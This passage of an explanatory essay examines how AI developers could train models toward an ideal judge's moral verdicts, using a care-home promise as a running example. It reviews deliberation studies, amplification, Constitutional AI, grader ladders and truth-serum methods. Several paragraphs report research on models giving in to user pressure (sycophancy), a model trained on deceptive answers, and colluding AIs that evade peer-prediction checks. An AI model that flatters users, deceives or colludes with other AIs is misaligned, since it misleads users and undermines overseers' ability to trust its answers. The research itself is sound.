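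In the second row, the algorithms lost little accuracy when they learned mostly from fast and medium judgments, which could save developers money. However, Evans and colleagues warn that their data made a poor test, because the fast and slow judgments were so similar that an algorithm could predict the slow ones fairly well just by predicting the fast ones. They recommend choosing tasks that need more thought and research, and on which a little extra work yields a slightly better answer.

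In the political task of an earlier pilot, Evans reports, people changed their minds, moving from one side of 50% to the other, 12% of the time in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth, though each period was three times as long as the one before. Their opinions may have been settling, but most people used much less time than they had, so some had probably just stopped thinking. Extra time also made people more confident. On political statements, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, and their squared error tended to rise.

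The last row of the table shows the result for an algorithm that knew every true answer and assumed that people knew them too. It did much worse than one that always guessed 50%. To predict people well, a system has to predict their mistakes. If an AI somehow knew the ideal judge's verdict on the care-home question and the panel concluded something else after 20 hours, the training would penalise the AI for giving that verdict.

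### Language models and changes of mind

Unlike the algorithms of 2018, language models can read a question that no one has answered and make a sensible prediction. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) found that they could predict the positions people held before and after reading an online debate about as well as humans could. But many readers keep the opinion they started with, so a model can predict their later positions well without understanding what changes people's minds.

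Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, provide a harder test. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced reading material. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and take the survey again.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event with 526 US voters. They had five language models answer the survey as individual participants, before and after reading a balanced briefing. On questions about the opposing party, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B moved in the same direction but five to seven times as far. DeepSeek V3's answers hardly moved, and GPT-5.1's became 0.50 points *more* hostile.

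The researchers then replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the shift in the real participants. A model's change of opinion after reading an argument is therefore poor evidence that the argument caused the change.

Newer models did no better on a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models the profiles of 498 real respondents and had the simulated respondents debate in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side, for the real panel and two of the models.

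| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, but the panel decided the opposite. A prediction that the three-day session would change nothing would have been off by a tenth of a percentage point.

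Debating also had little effect on the outcome of the simulated debates. When Jang and colleagues hid the simulated citizens' contributions from one another, the final shares differed by at most nine points from those after a debate. They also showed each simulated citizen the same argument against its position under different labels. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the label said the argument was their own earlier statement. In every model, fewer switched when the label attributed the argument to another participant than when it named no source.

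These failures don't show that the training scheme would fail, because neither team trained its models on the results of real deliberation. The models also got a reduced version of the event, with no experts to question. Training may help considerably. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for individual people in groups trying to agree on a statement about a political issue, and concluded that this was feasible. But the people in those groups wrote an opinion and a critique, which involves much less deliberation than thinking about a promise for 20 hours.

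Short conversations may give some idea of where longer ones lead. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with language models for about ten minutes. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in four earlier deliberative polls. There was no such pattern among people who chatted with a model about travel instead. A developer might therefore use ten-minute conversations as a quick signal, much as Evans and colleagues hoped to use fast judgments.

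The resemblance was only partial, since the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but did not narrow in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls. A model might influence people in the same direction by quite different means, or might sometimes give them better information than the poll did, which training shouldn't penalize.

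### Building a long deliberation from short ones

Few people would spend 100 hours on a stranger's question. Christiano proposes assembling a long deliberation from short ones. One person spends an hour on the question and can consult assistants, who can consult assistants of their own. If there are two levels of assistants and everyone above the bottom level consults ten, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 hours of work, although no one works for more than an hour.

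Hiring 110 assistants for every question would be expensive. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei use copies of the AI in training instead:

1. A person receives the care-home question and divides it into smaller ones, such as what the father understood by the promise and what the children would lose.
2. Copies of the AI answer the smaller questions.
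3. The person reads their answers and decides how to answer the original question.
4. The AI learns to predict the person's final answer directly.
5. Copies of the improved AI serve as the assistants in the next round.

In each round, the AI learns to do alone what a person and several assistants did in the round before, so the next person has more capable help. After many rounds, if all goes well, it can predict the conclusion of a deliberation far too large for anyone to carry out. Ought regards predicting slow judgments as similar to an early version of step 4.

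The method works best when the answers to the small questions settle the large one. Arbital's essay gives the example of asking whether White can win a game of chess. A person can list White's possible moves and ask assistants whether White wins after each. If the assistants are right, the person will be too, because the rules of chess determine how to combine their answers. No such rules exist for combining what the father understood with what the children would lose. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that they have "no external measure" of a good answer, and that the standard is implicit in how the person combines the parts.

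Errors can enter at every step. In step 1, the person may leave out an important question, such as what the father would miss about his house. In step 2, an assistant may be wrong. If each of the 111 answers had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about two in three. The people higher up might catch it, but Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where checking helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. In step 3, someone who has searched through many arguments may settle on one that is persuasive but false. The AI's predictions in step 4 are imperfect, and step 5 builds the next round on them. Jarrett and colleagues note that even small differences between a model and the person it represents can compound as an interaction continues. Adding assistants won't correct an error that they all share, just as adding debaters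 won't if they are copies of one model.

It is also unclear whether 111 separate hours are equivalent to one long deliberation. Someone who spends weeks visiting the home and sitting with their father may come to see the promise differently, and no written answer to a smaller question would convey that change. Developers could test this by having people spend 20 hours on each of 100 questions and checking whether teams working on the same questions in one-hour pieces reach the same conclusions.

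Letting a single model reason for longer is cheaper still, but it may not improve the model's judgment. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how long models deliberated and found that no model's biases reliably declined with more deliberation. One of these biases was anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned beforehand. Unlike longer deliberation, making the model restate that number before answering reduced anchoring on every question that tested for it. A good procedure may therefore improve a simulated deliberation more than extra time does.

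### Extending the trend

Suppose an AI learns to predict the panel's 20-hour conclusions very well. For a question *q*, it has learned to give the panel's conclusion, P₂₀(*q*), but its answer is correct only if it equals J\*(*q*), the verdict of an ideal judge whom no one can consult.

On yes-or-no questions, suppose the AI matches the panel 90% of the time, and the panel would match the ideal judge 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the AI gives the verdict in 74% of cases:

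0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The second term covers cases in which the AI mispredicts the panel and the panel is wrong. If the panel matched the ideal judge only 60% of the time, the figure would drop to 58%. The developer can measure the AI's 90% accuracy at predicting the panel and improve it with more training, but cannot find out whether the panel matches the ideal judge 80% or 60% of the time.

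That number depends partly on who is on the panel and what they read. A panel of adult children and a panel of care-home residents might still disagree about the promise after 20 hours. Hewitt and colleagues concede that the experts who choose the reading material for a deliberative poll can't do so from a neutral standpoint, and that the practice comes from Western liberal democracy. A developer that recruits a panel and prepares its briefing is choosing idealizing conditions, even if it doesn't call them that.

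The number of hours people spend on a question can also change the majority's answer. Suppose a large panel considers the care-home question for 100 hours, and the organisers record its opinion along the way. The share who think the asker should keep the promise is 65% after one hour, 53% after ten hours and 47% after 100 hours. At 20 hours, it would probably be about 51%. An AI trained on the majority view at 20 hours would tell the asker to keep their father at home, while one trained on the view at 100 hours would tell them to move him.

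It is tempting to say that the ideal judge, who reflects for longer than anyone, would also recommend the move. But at least two simple curves pass exactly through the three recorded points:

| Hours of deliberation | If each shift is half the last | If the trend turns back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 47% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 42.5% | 53% |
| 100,000 | about 42% | 65% |

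On the first curve, support for the promise levels off at 41%. On the second, which is quadratic, people eventually return to their original view after finding better reasons for it. Both curves fit the recorded figures equally well. Having a panel deliberate for 1,000 hours might show which curve is right, but it would take each member half a working year and could still leave open what they would decide after 10,000 hours.

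A record of successful extrapolation would justify some confidence. Researchers could take many questions, use people's opinions after one and ten hours to predict their opinions after 100, and see which curve predicts best. If one curve worked on nearly all the questions, it would be reasonable to use it for 1,000 hours, but less reasonable to use it for the ideal judge, who differs from the panel in more than hours. Theory can't yet provide the missing support. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that many mathematical models of opinion change fail to explain how opinions mix during deliberation.

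It would also help to compare people who start with different views. If those who began by favouring the promise and those who began by favouring the move both drifted towards the same answer, their starting values would seem to matter less. If they drifted apart, each starting point might lead to a different verdict, with no single one to extrapolate to.

The panel members' reasons for changing their minds may be the best guide to whether the trend should be extended. Suppose most of them had learned that part-time work wouldn't cover the rent, or that most fathers settle in within a few months. An ideal judge would know these things too, so the shift is probably towards the ideal judge's verdict, and it should level off once everyone has learned the relevant facts. If they had instead grown tired of the subject or given in to a confident member, an ideal judge would not share their reason,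 and extending the trend would be a mistake.

Some members might give neither kind of reason and say only that the promise mattered less to them the longer they thought about it. One developer could see this as wisdom, and another as the kind of wearing down that a promise is supposed to withstand. The two developers could agree on every figure the panel produced and still disagree about whether to extend the curve.

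## Training when no person can supply the verdict

A panel of people can't judge answers that depend on more reflection than people have time for, or on reasoning that people can't follow. To improve an AI's answers of this kind, a developer has to get the training signal from somewhere else. It could ask a model to imagine what a wise person would decide, have each generation of AIs grade the next, pick AIs by their results in other subjects, or score answers against one another.

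### Asking a model what a wise person would say

The cheapest replacement for a panel is a model that imagines a good judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used one to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people which replies were harmful. They wrote 16 short principles. One of them asked for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The training had five steps:

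1. The assistant writes two replies to the same message.
2. A second model, called the feedback model, reads the conversation, one principle picked at random, and the two replies, marked A and B.
3. The researchers record how likely the feedback model is to answer "A" and how likely it is to answer "B".
4. They scale the two probabilities so that they add up to one, and use them as labels to train a third model, which learns to score replies.
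5. Reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards replies with high scores.

Suppose reply A tells the care-home asker to move their father, and reply B tells them to keep the promise. If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 42% and "B" a probability of 28%, the label for A is:

0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6

The label is the model's own guess at what a wise person would say, and asking again only produces the same guess. If the model gives promises too little weight, its guess will probably do the same, much as believers' estimates of God's views changed along with their own. The training then rewards the assistant for making the same mistake.

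Bai and colleagues found that the labels were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that a label of 0.8 agreed with the researchers' own rankings about 80% of the time. But they were training the assistant to handle harmful requests, such as for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, where most people would recognise a bad reply.

The strength of a label can depend on how the developer asks for it. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers had to limit them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the assistant learned to give more extreme replies. With too much training, the assistant also began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile messages. Reading a few replies is enough to notice such a phrase, but not to notice that the assistant gives promises slightly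 too much or too little weight.

AI companies still describe good behaviour by reference to an admirable person or agent. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles for its Claude models with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. The document's central ethical aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", whereas the feedback model in 2022 only had to imagine a wise person. Claude uses the document to write training material for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. But if Claude ranks two replies to the care-home question, the ranking is still Claude's own estimate of which reply is wiser.

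OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. In a summary of that framework, OpenAI compares its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps users make their own best decisions and doesn't steer them with an agenda. Such an assistant might not tell the care-home asker what to do. Anyone grading a model's reply by that standard would still have to guess which considerations the assistant would raise and how much it would say about each.

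Asking a model what a wise person would decide may still improve its answers. The Christians in Fiji gave a more impartial answer for God than for themselves, and a model that usually sides with its user might do so less when answering for a wise stranger. A developer can test this by having the asker and the sister each tell the story and comparing the model's answers. The test would not show whether the imagined stranger gives the promise the right weight.

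### A ladder of graders

If the grader's judgment is the weak point, a developer could try to produce better graders. Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" for this. Human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical skill, and developers modify the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, though an absurd enough conclusion is a sign that the reasoning went wrong.

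The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match.

This has to remain true at every level. Suppose we could measure philosophical skill in points, and a grader could tell better work from worse up to one point above its own level. If that margin never changed, ten generations would climb ten points. But if it halved each time, the total climb would be:

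1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

The total gain would never exceed two points, however many generations there were. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the ability to recognise good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to do it, but would find it surprising if the pattern stopped abruptly. The halving example shows that improvement could stall even if the pattern faded gradually.

Others doubt the premise. One commenter on the essay at Forethought didn't find it at all obvious that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they do it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, was sceptical that AIs could evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. He and Bentham's Bulldog also discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy. Parfit's reputation is weak evidence that we could, because he was only as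 far above other philosophers as a human can be, and they had decades to argue about his work.

Even perfect graders of reasoning might not settle the care-home question. Bentham's Bulldog grants that the ideal Kantian, who puts duties first, may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, the answerers with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could both climb the whole ladder while giving opposite advice. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may similarly reveal which moral theory is right. But biologists also had fossils and experiments to correct them, and ethics probably has nothing similar.

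Small biases could also build up over generations. Suppose graders slightly prefer arguments from consequences, because these are easier to defend, and each generation therefore gives benefits 0.02 more weight than the last. After 20 generations, a weight of 0.3 has become 0.7, and the AI's advice has reversed. No single step would look alarming. The philosophers who started the ladder would see that the advice had changed, but they couldn't tell whether this was moral progress or accumulated bias.

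They could prevent such changes by having graders reject strange conclusions. But rejecting moral conclusions because they seem weird could lock in mediocre ones, a danger that also came up in the podcast. If philosophers in a slaveholding society had been the graders, they might have taken opposition to slavery as a sign of bad reasoning, and every later generation of graders would have inherited their standards.

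A ladder therefore can't detect an error that the graders share with the AIs they grade. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and looking for convergence. If one ladder began with Kantians and another with utilitarians, and both ended by telling the asker to move their father, that would be better evidence than either ladder alone. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the AIs on both ladders had learned from the same text.

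### Picking the best reasoners

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman, which takes its grades from outside philosophy:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases more than general principles, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less closely.
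2. Test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Keep the ones that do best.
4. Ask them the questions that no one can check, and trust what they answer.

This test checks forecasts against what happens, so an AI can't pass it by sharing its grader's opinions. The test measures how well each set of rules works on checkable questions. To use the result in ethics, a developer has to assume that the same rules work there.

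There are good reasons to expect some transfer. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but it gave them a general ability to reason that they can also use for philosophy. Many moral mistakes also come from ordinary faults in thinking. For example, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI without that fault would probably be a better moral adviser as well as a better forecaster. In the earlier example, 18 of 30 wrong answers rested on a false claim or a bad inference, and a better reasoner could avoid many of those.

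The other 12 answers were wrong only in their weighting, and better reasoning might not help with them. As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, an AI may need the right starting intuitions to reach the right moral view, and careful reflection may only make its beliefs more coherent, which isn't the same as correct. Suppose a developer tests four AIs:

| Rules of reasoning | Weight on benefits | Checkable questions answered correctly | Advice to the care-home asker |
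|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 95% | Move him |
| Careful | 0.3 | 95% | Keep the promise |
| Careless | 0.7 | 80% | Move him |
| Careless | 0.3 | 80% | Keep the promise |

The test eliminates both careless AIs but can't distinguish between the careful ones, because no theorem or weather forecast depends on how much a promise matters. If the developer had trained only the first AI and the last, the one that recommends the move would have scored higher and been selected, but for reasons unrelated to promises.

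Bentham's Bulldog also suggests mixing the views of the best AIs, so that no single AI's quirks decide the outcome. Here the two careful AIs' weights average 0.5, so a benefit of 10 and a breach of 10 cancel out and the asker gets no advice.

Accurate intuitions in one area may go along with accurate intuitions in another. An AI might undervalue promises because it misjudges how people feel when someone breaks one, and that misjudgment would also make it worse at predicting what people do. A test of its predictions would then count against it for a relevant reason, but the developer would have to know that the two errors had a common cause.

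One reader of the essay argued that if checkable and uncheckable subjects differ in relevant ways, people should think carefully about the differences and adjust for them. A reply suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. This would eliminate AIs with very odd values, but as with other tests that use secure verdicts, AIs that disagree only about close calls would pass. The first reader also wanted to ask whether the AIs' basic rules seem plausible in themselves. That is sensible, but it leaves the last step to human judgment, which the plan was supposed to improve on.

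### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has long worried about whether AIs will be good at philosophy. Much of Dai's writing on this concerns *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. Dai has written that we seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. This is a problem for Shulman's plan because no one can say whether the skills that bring success in science are the ones needed for ethics.

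Dai also thinks it is very risky to count on language models being good at philosophy by default. In Dai's view, people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. If that is right, the ladder is unreliable from the first step.

In June 2026, Forethought published an interview in which Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can grade answers automatically during training in mathematics but not in ethics. Askers would also find the lag hard to notice. Someone who has checked many of an AI's answers and found them all correct will be inclined to trust its advice about their father, which they can't check.

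Few people seem to be working on the problem. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai reports making little progress alone and asks why virtually nobody else is interested in making sure AIs are philosophically competent. Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that fails, Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to get closer to the right answers than humans do. The two might agree about how well a particular AI does philosophy today and still disagree about whether to trust it on a question that no philosopher can answer.

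### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004, Dražen Prelec published a way to reward honest answers without knowing the correct ones, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

If 60% of people say yes and the geometric mean of the predictions was 50% for each answer, people who said yes score ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and people who said no score ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. Respondents also earn a second score for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

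The scoring works because people can treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone in a town knows that either 60% or 40% of residents think a promise like the asker's is binding, and that the two figures are equally likely. A resident who thinks it is binding has some evidence for the higher figure, and should now consider it 60% likely. This resident will predict a share of 52%:

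0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

Residents who disagree will predict 48%. So people on each side expect their own opinion to be more common than the other side expects it to be. If everyone else in a large town answers honestly, a resident who thinks the promise is binding can expect about 0.02 points for saying so and about −0.06 for saying the opposite.

This calculation doesn't use the ideal judge's verdict. Residents who think the promise is binding will score best by saying so, even if the judge would decide that it isn't. The score rewards them for reporting what they think, and they could all be mistaken.

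Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a small language model not to give in to users. They asked the model true-or-false questions while a user pressed an opinion on it, and treated 64 of its replies to the same question as answers from 64 respondents. Training reduced the share of test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%, and raised the model's accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. A version trained on the correct answers did about equally well. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and four other models improved less or not at all on these questions.

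The model's accuracy without pressure didn't improve, which makes sense if the training stopped the model from hiding what it believed but taught it no new facts. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness", and that a model with mistaken beliefs would keep them. They also prove that a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe would receive as much reward as an honest group. Such training might stop the care-home AI from telling the asker what they want to hear, but if the AI undervalues promises, it would then give the same bad advice whatever the asker hoped for.

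A related method, peer prediction, rewards an answer for helping someone predict other answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had one AI, the expert, predict a second AI's answer before and after seeing a third AI's answer. If seeing the third AI's answer raises the expert's probability for the second AI's actual answer from 50% to 80%, the third AI's answer scores log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was about a sixtieth of its size.

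This is an impressive result for questions with correct answers. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 such questions, hiding the answer keys during training and using them only to measure accuracy. Only one of the four AIs whose answers they scored had instructions to deceive, so truthful answers probably helped to predict one another. But answers from AIs that share a bias also help to predict one another. If most AIs undervalue promises, one that also undervalues them will help the expert predict the others, and the method will reward it. Qiu and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI would privately give, and their theorems don't cover groups of AIs that collude.

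### When agreement points to the truth

Prelec and two colleagues later turned the truth serum into a method for finding correct answers. Their 2017 rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. It works when a minority knows the truth and knows that most people will get it wrong.

The rule has some appeal in ethics. Suppose 10% of people in a slaveholding society condemn slavery, and they correctly predict that 10% will. The other 90% hardly ever hear such views and predict 5%. The average prediction is 5.5%, which is below the actual 10%, so condemning slavery is "surprisingly popular" and the rule selects the right answer. But a sect of the same size that believed disobedient children should be killed would produce the same numbers if its members knew how unpopular their view was, and the rule would select that view too.

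Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this rule and four other ways of combining answers from five language models. They took 25 answers from each model, or 125 votes per question. None of the five rules was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, picking the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth. They tended to agree even when shown random characters and made to choose a letter from A to D, so shared knowledge can't be the only reason they agree.

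Agreement between models is much more useful in some kinds of mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a method that picks the answer on which different models agree. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% when a single model picked its own most frequent answer. The correct answer to each problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely give the same wrong number. A yes-or-no question, such as whether to move the father, has only one wrong answer, so all the models that get it wrong will agree.

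Polling several AIs may still help developers choose which questions to check. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests using polls to flag questions for extra checking, for instance by a human. A developer with the resources for 20 hours of deliberation on 100 questions might choose some that divide the models, but should pick the rest at random, because a mistake that all the models share would not cause a disagreement.

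### What the standard still does

If the ideal judge can't grade an answer, a developer may wonder why it should keep the standard at all. If the feedback model defined the correct answer instead, it could never be wrong, and the developer would have no reason to look for a better one. The ideal-judge standard makes every grader a proxy that might be mistaken, and gives reasons for preferring some proxies to others. For example, a developer might have to choose between these panels:

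| Panel | What it knows | Stake in the outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The asker's account | None | 1 hour |
| B | The asker's account, the father's wishes and the home's inspection reports | None | 20 hours |
| C | The same as B | Members would inherit the father's house | 40 hours |

Panel B meets the standard better than panel A, because B knows more, thinks for longer and is just as impartial. The standard doesn't rank B against C, because C has more time but also a stake in the outcome. The developer would have to decide how much extra time makes up for a conflict of interest.

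Panel B could still do worse than panel A on a particular question. The father may have told everyone that he dreads the home, while the inspection reports omit that most residents who felt that way were content within months. Panel B would then know more than panel A but have a more misleading picture. The standard gives the developer a good reason to choose B but no estimate of how much better B is.

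A developer can also use the standard to correct some faults without knowing any verdicts. An ideal judge wouldn't change its verdict because the sister told the story, the home came second in a list, or the AI's maker owned the home. A developer can test whether any of these details changes an AI's answer, and penalise the AI if it does.

Correcting a fault in an AI usually makes its answers more trustworthy, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose an asker is deciding whether to break a promise by moving their father, and the move has a benefit of 10 and a breach of 11. The correct weight for each is 0.5, so the correct score is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, and the asker should keep the promise. An AI that weights the benefit at 0.6 and the breach at 0.4 scores the move 6 − 4.4 = +1.6, but its bias against change subtracts 2 points. The final score is −0.4, so the AI gives the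 right advice because its two faults offset each other. If the developer removes only the bias, the score rises to +1.6 and the AI will tell the asker to move their father.

A developer could do all of this well and still not know how often its AI's answers match the ideal judge's verdict. It can measure how often the AI agrees with the feedback model, matches panel B or forecasts correctly, but no formula can convert those figures into the one it needs. The developer can tell the care-home asker who was on panel B and how often the AI correctly predicts what that panel would decide after 20 hours.
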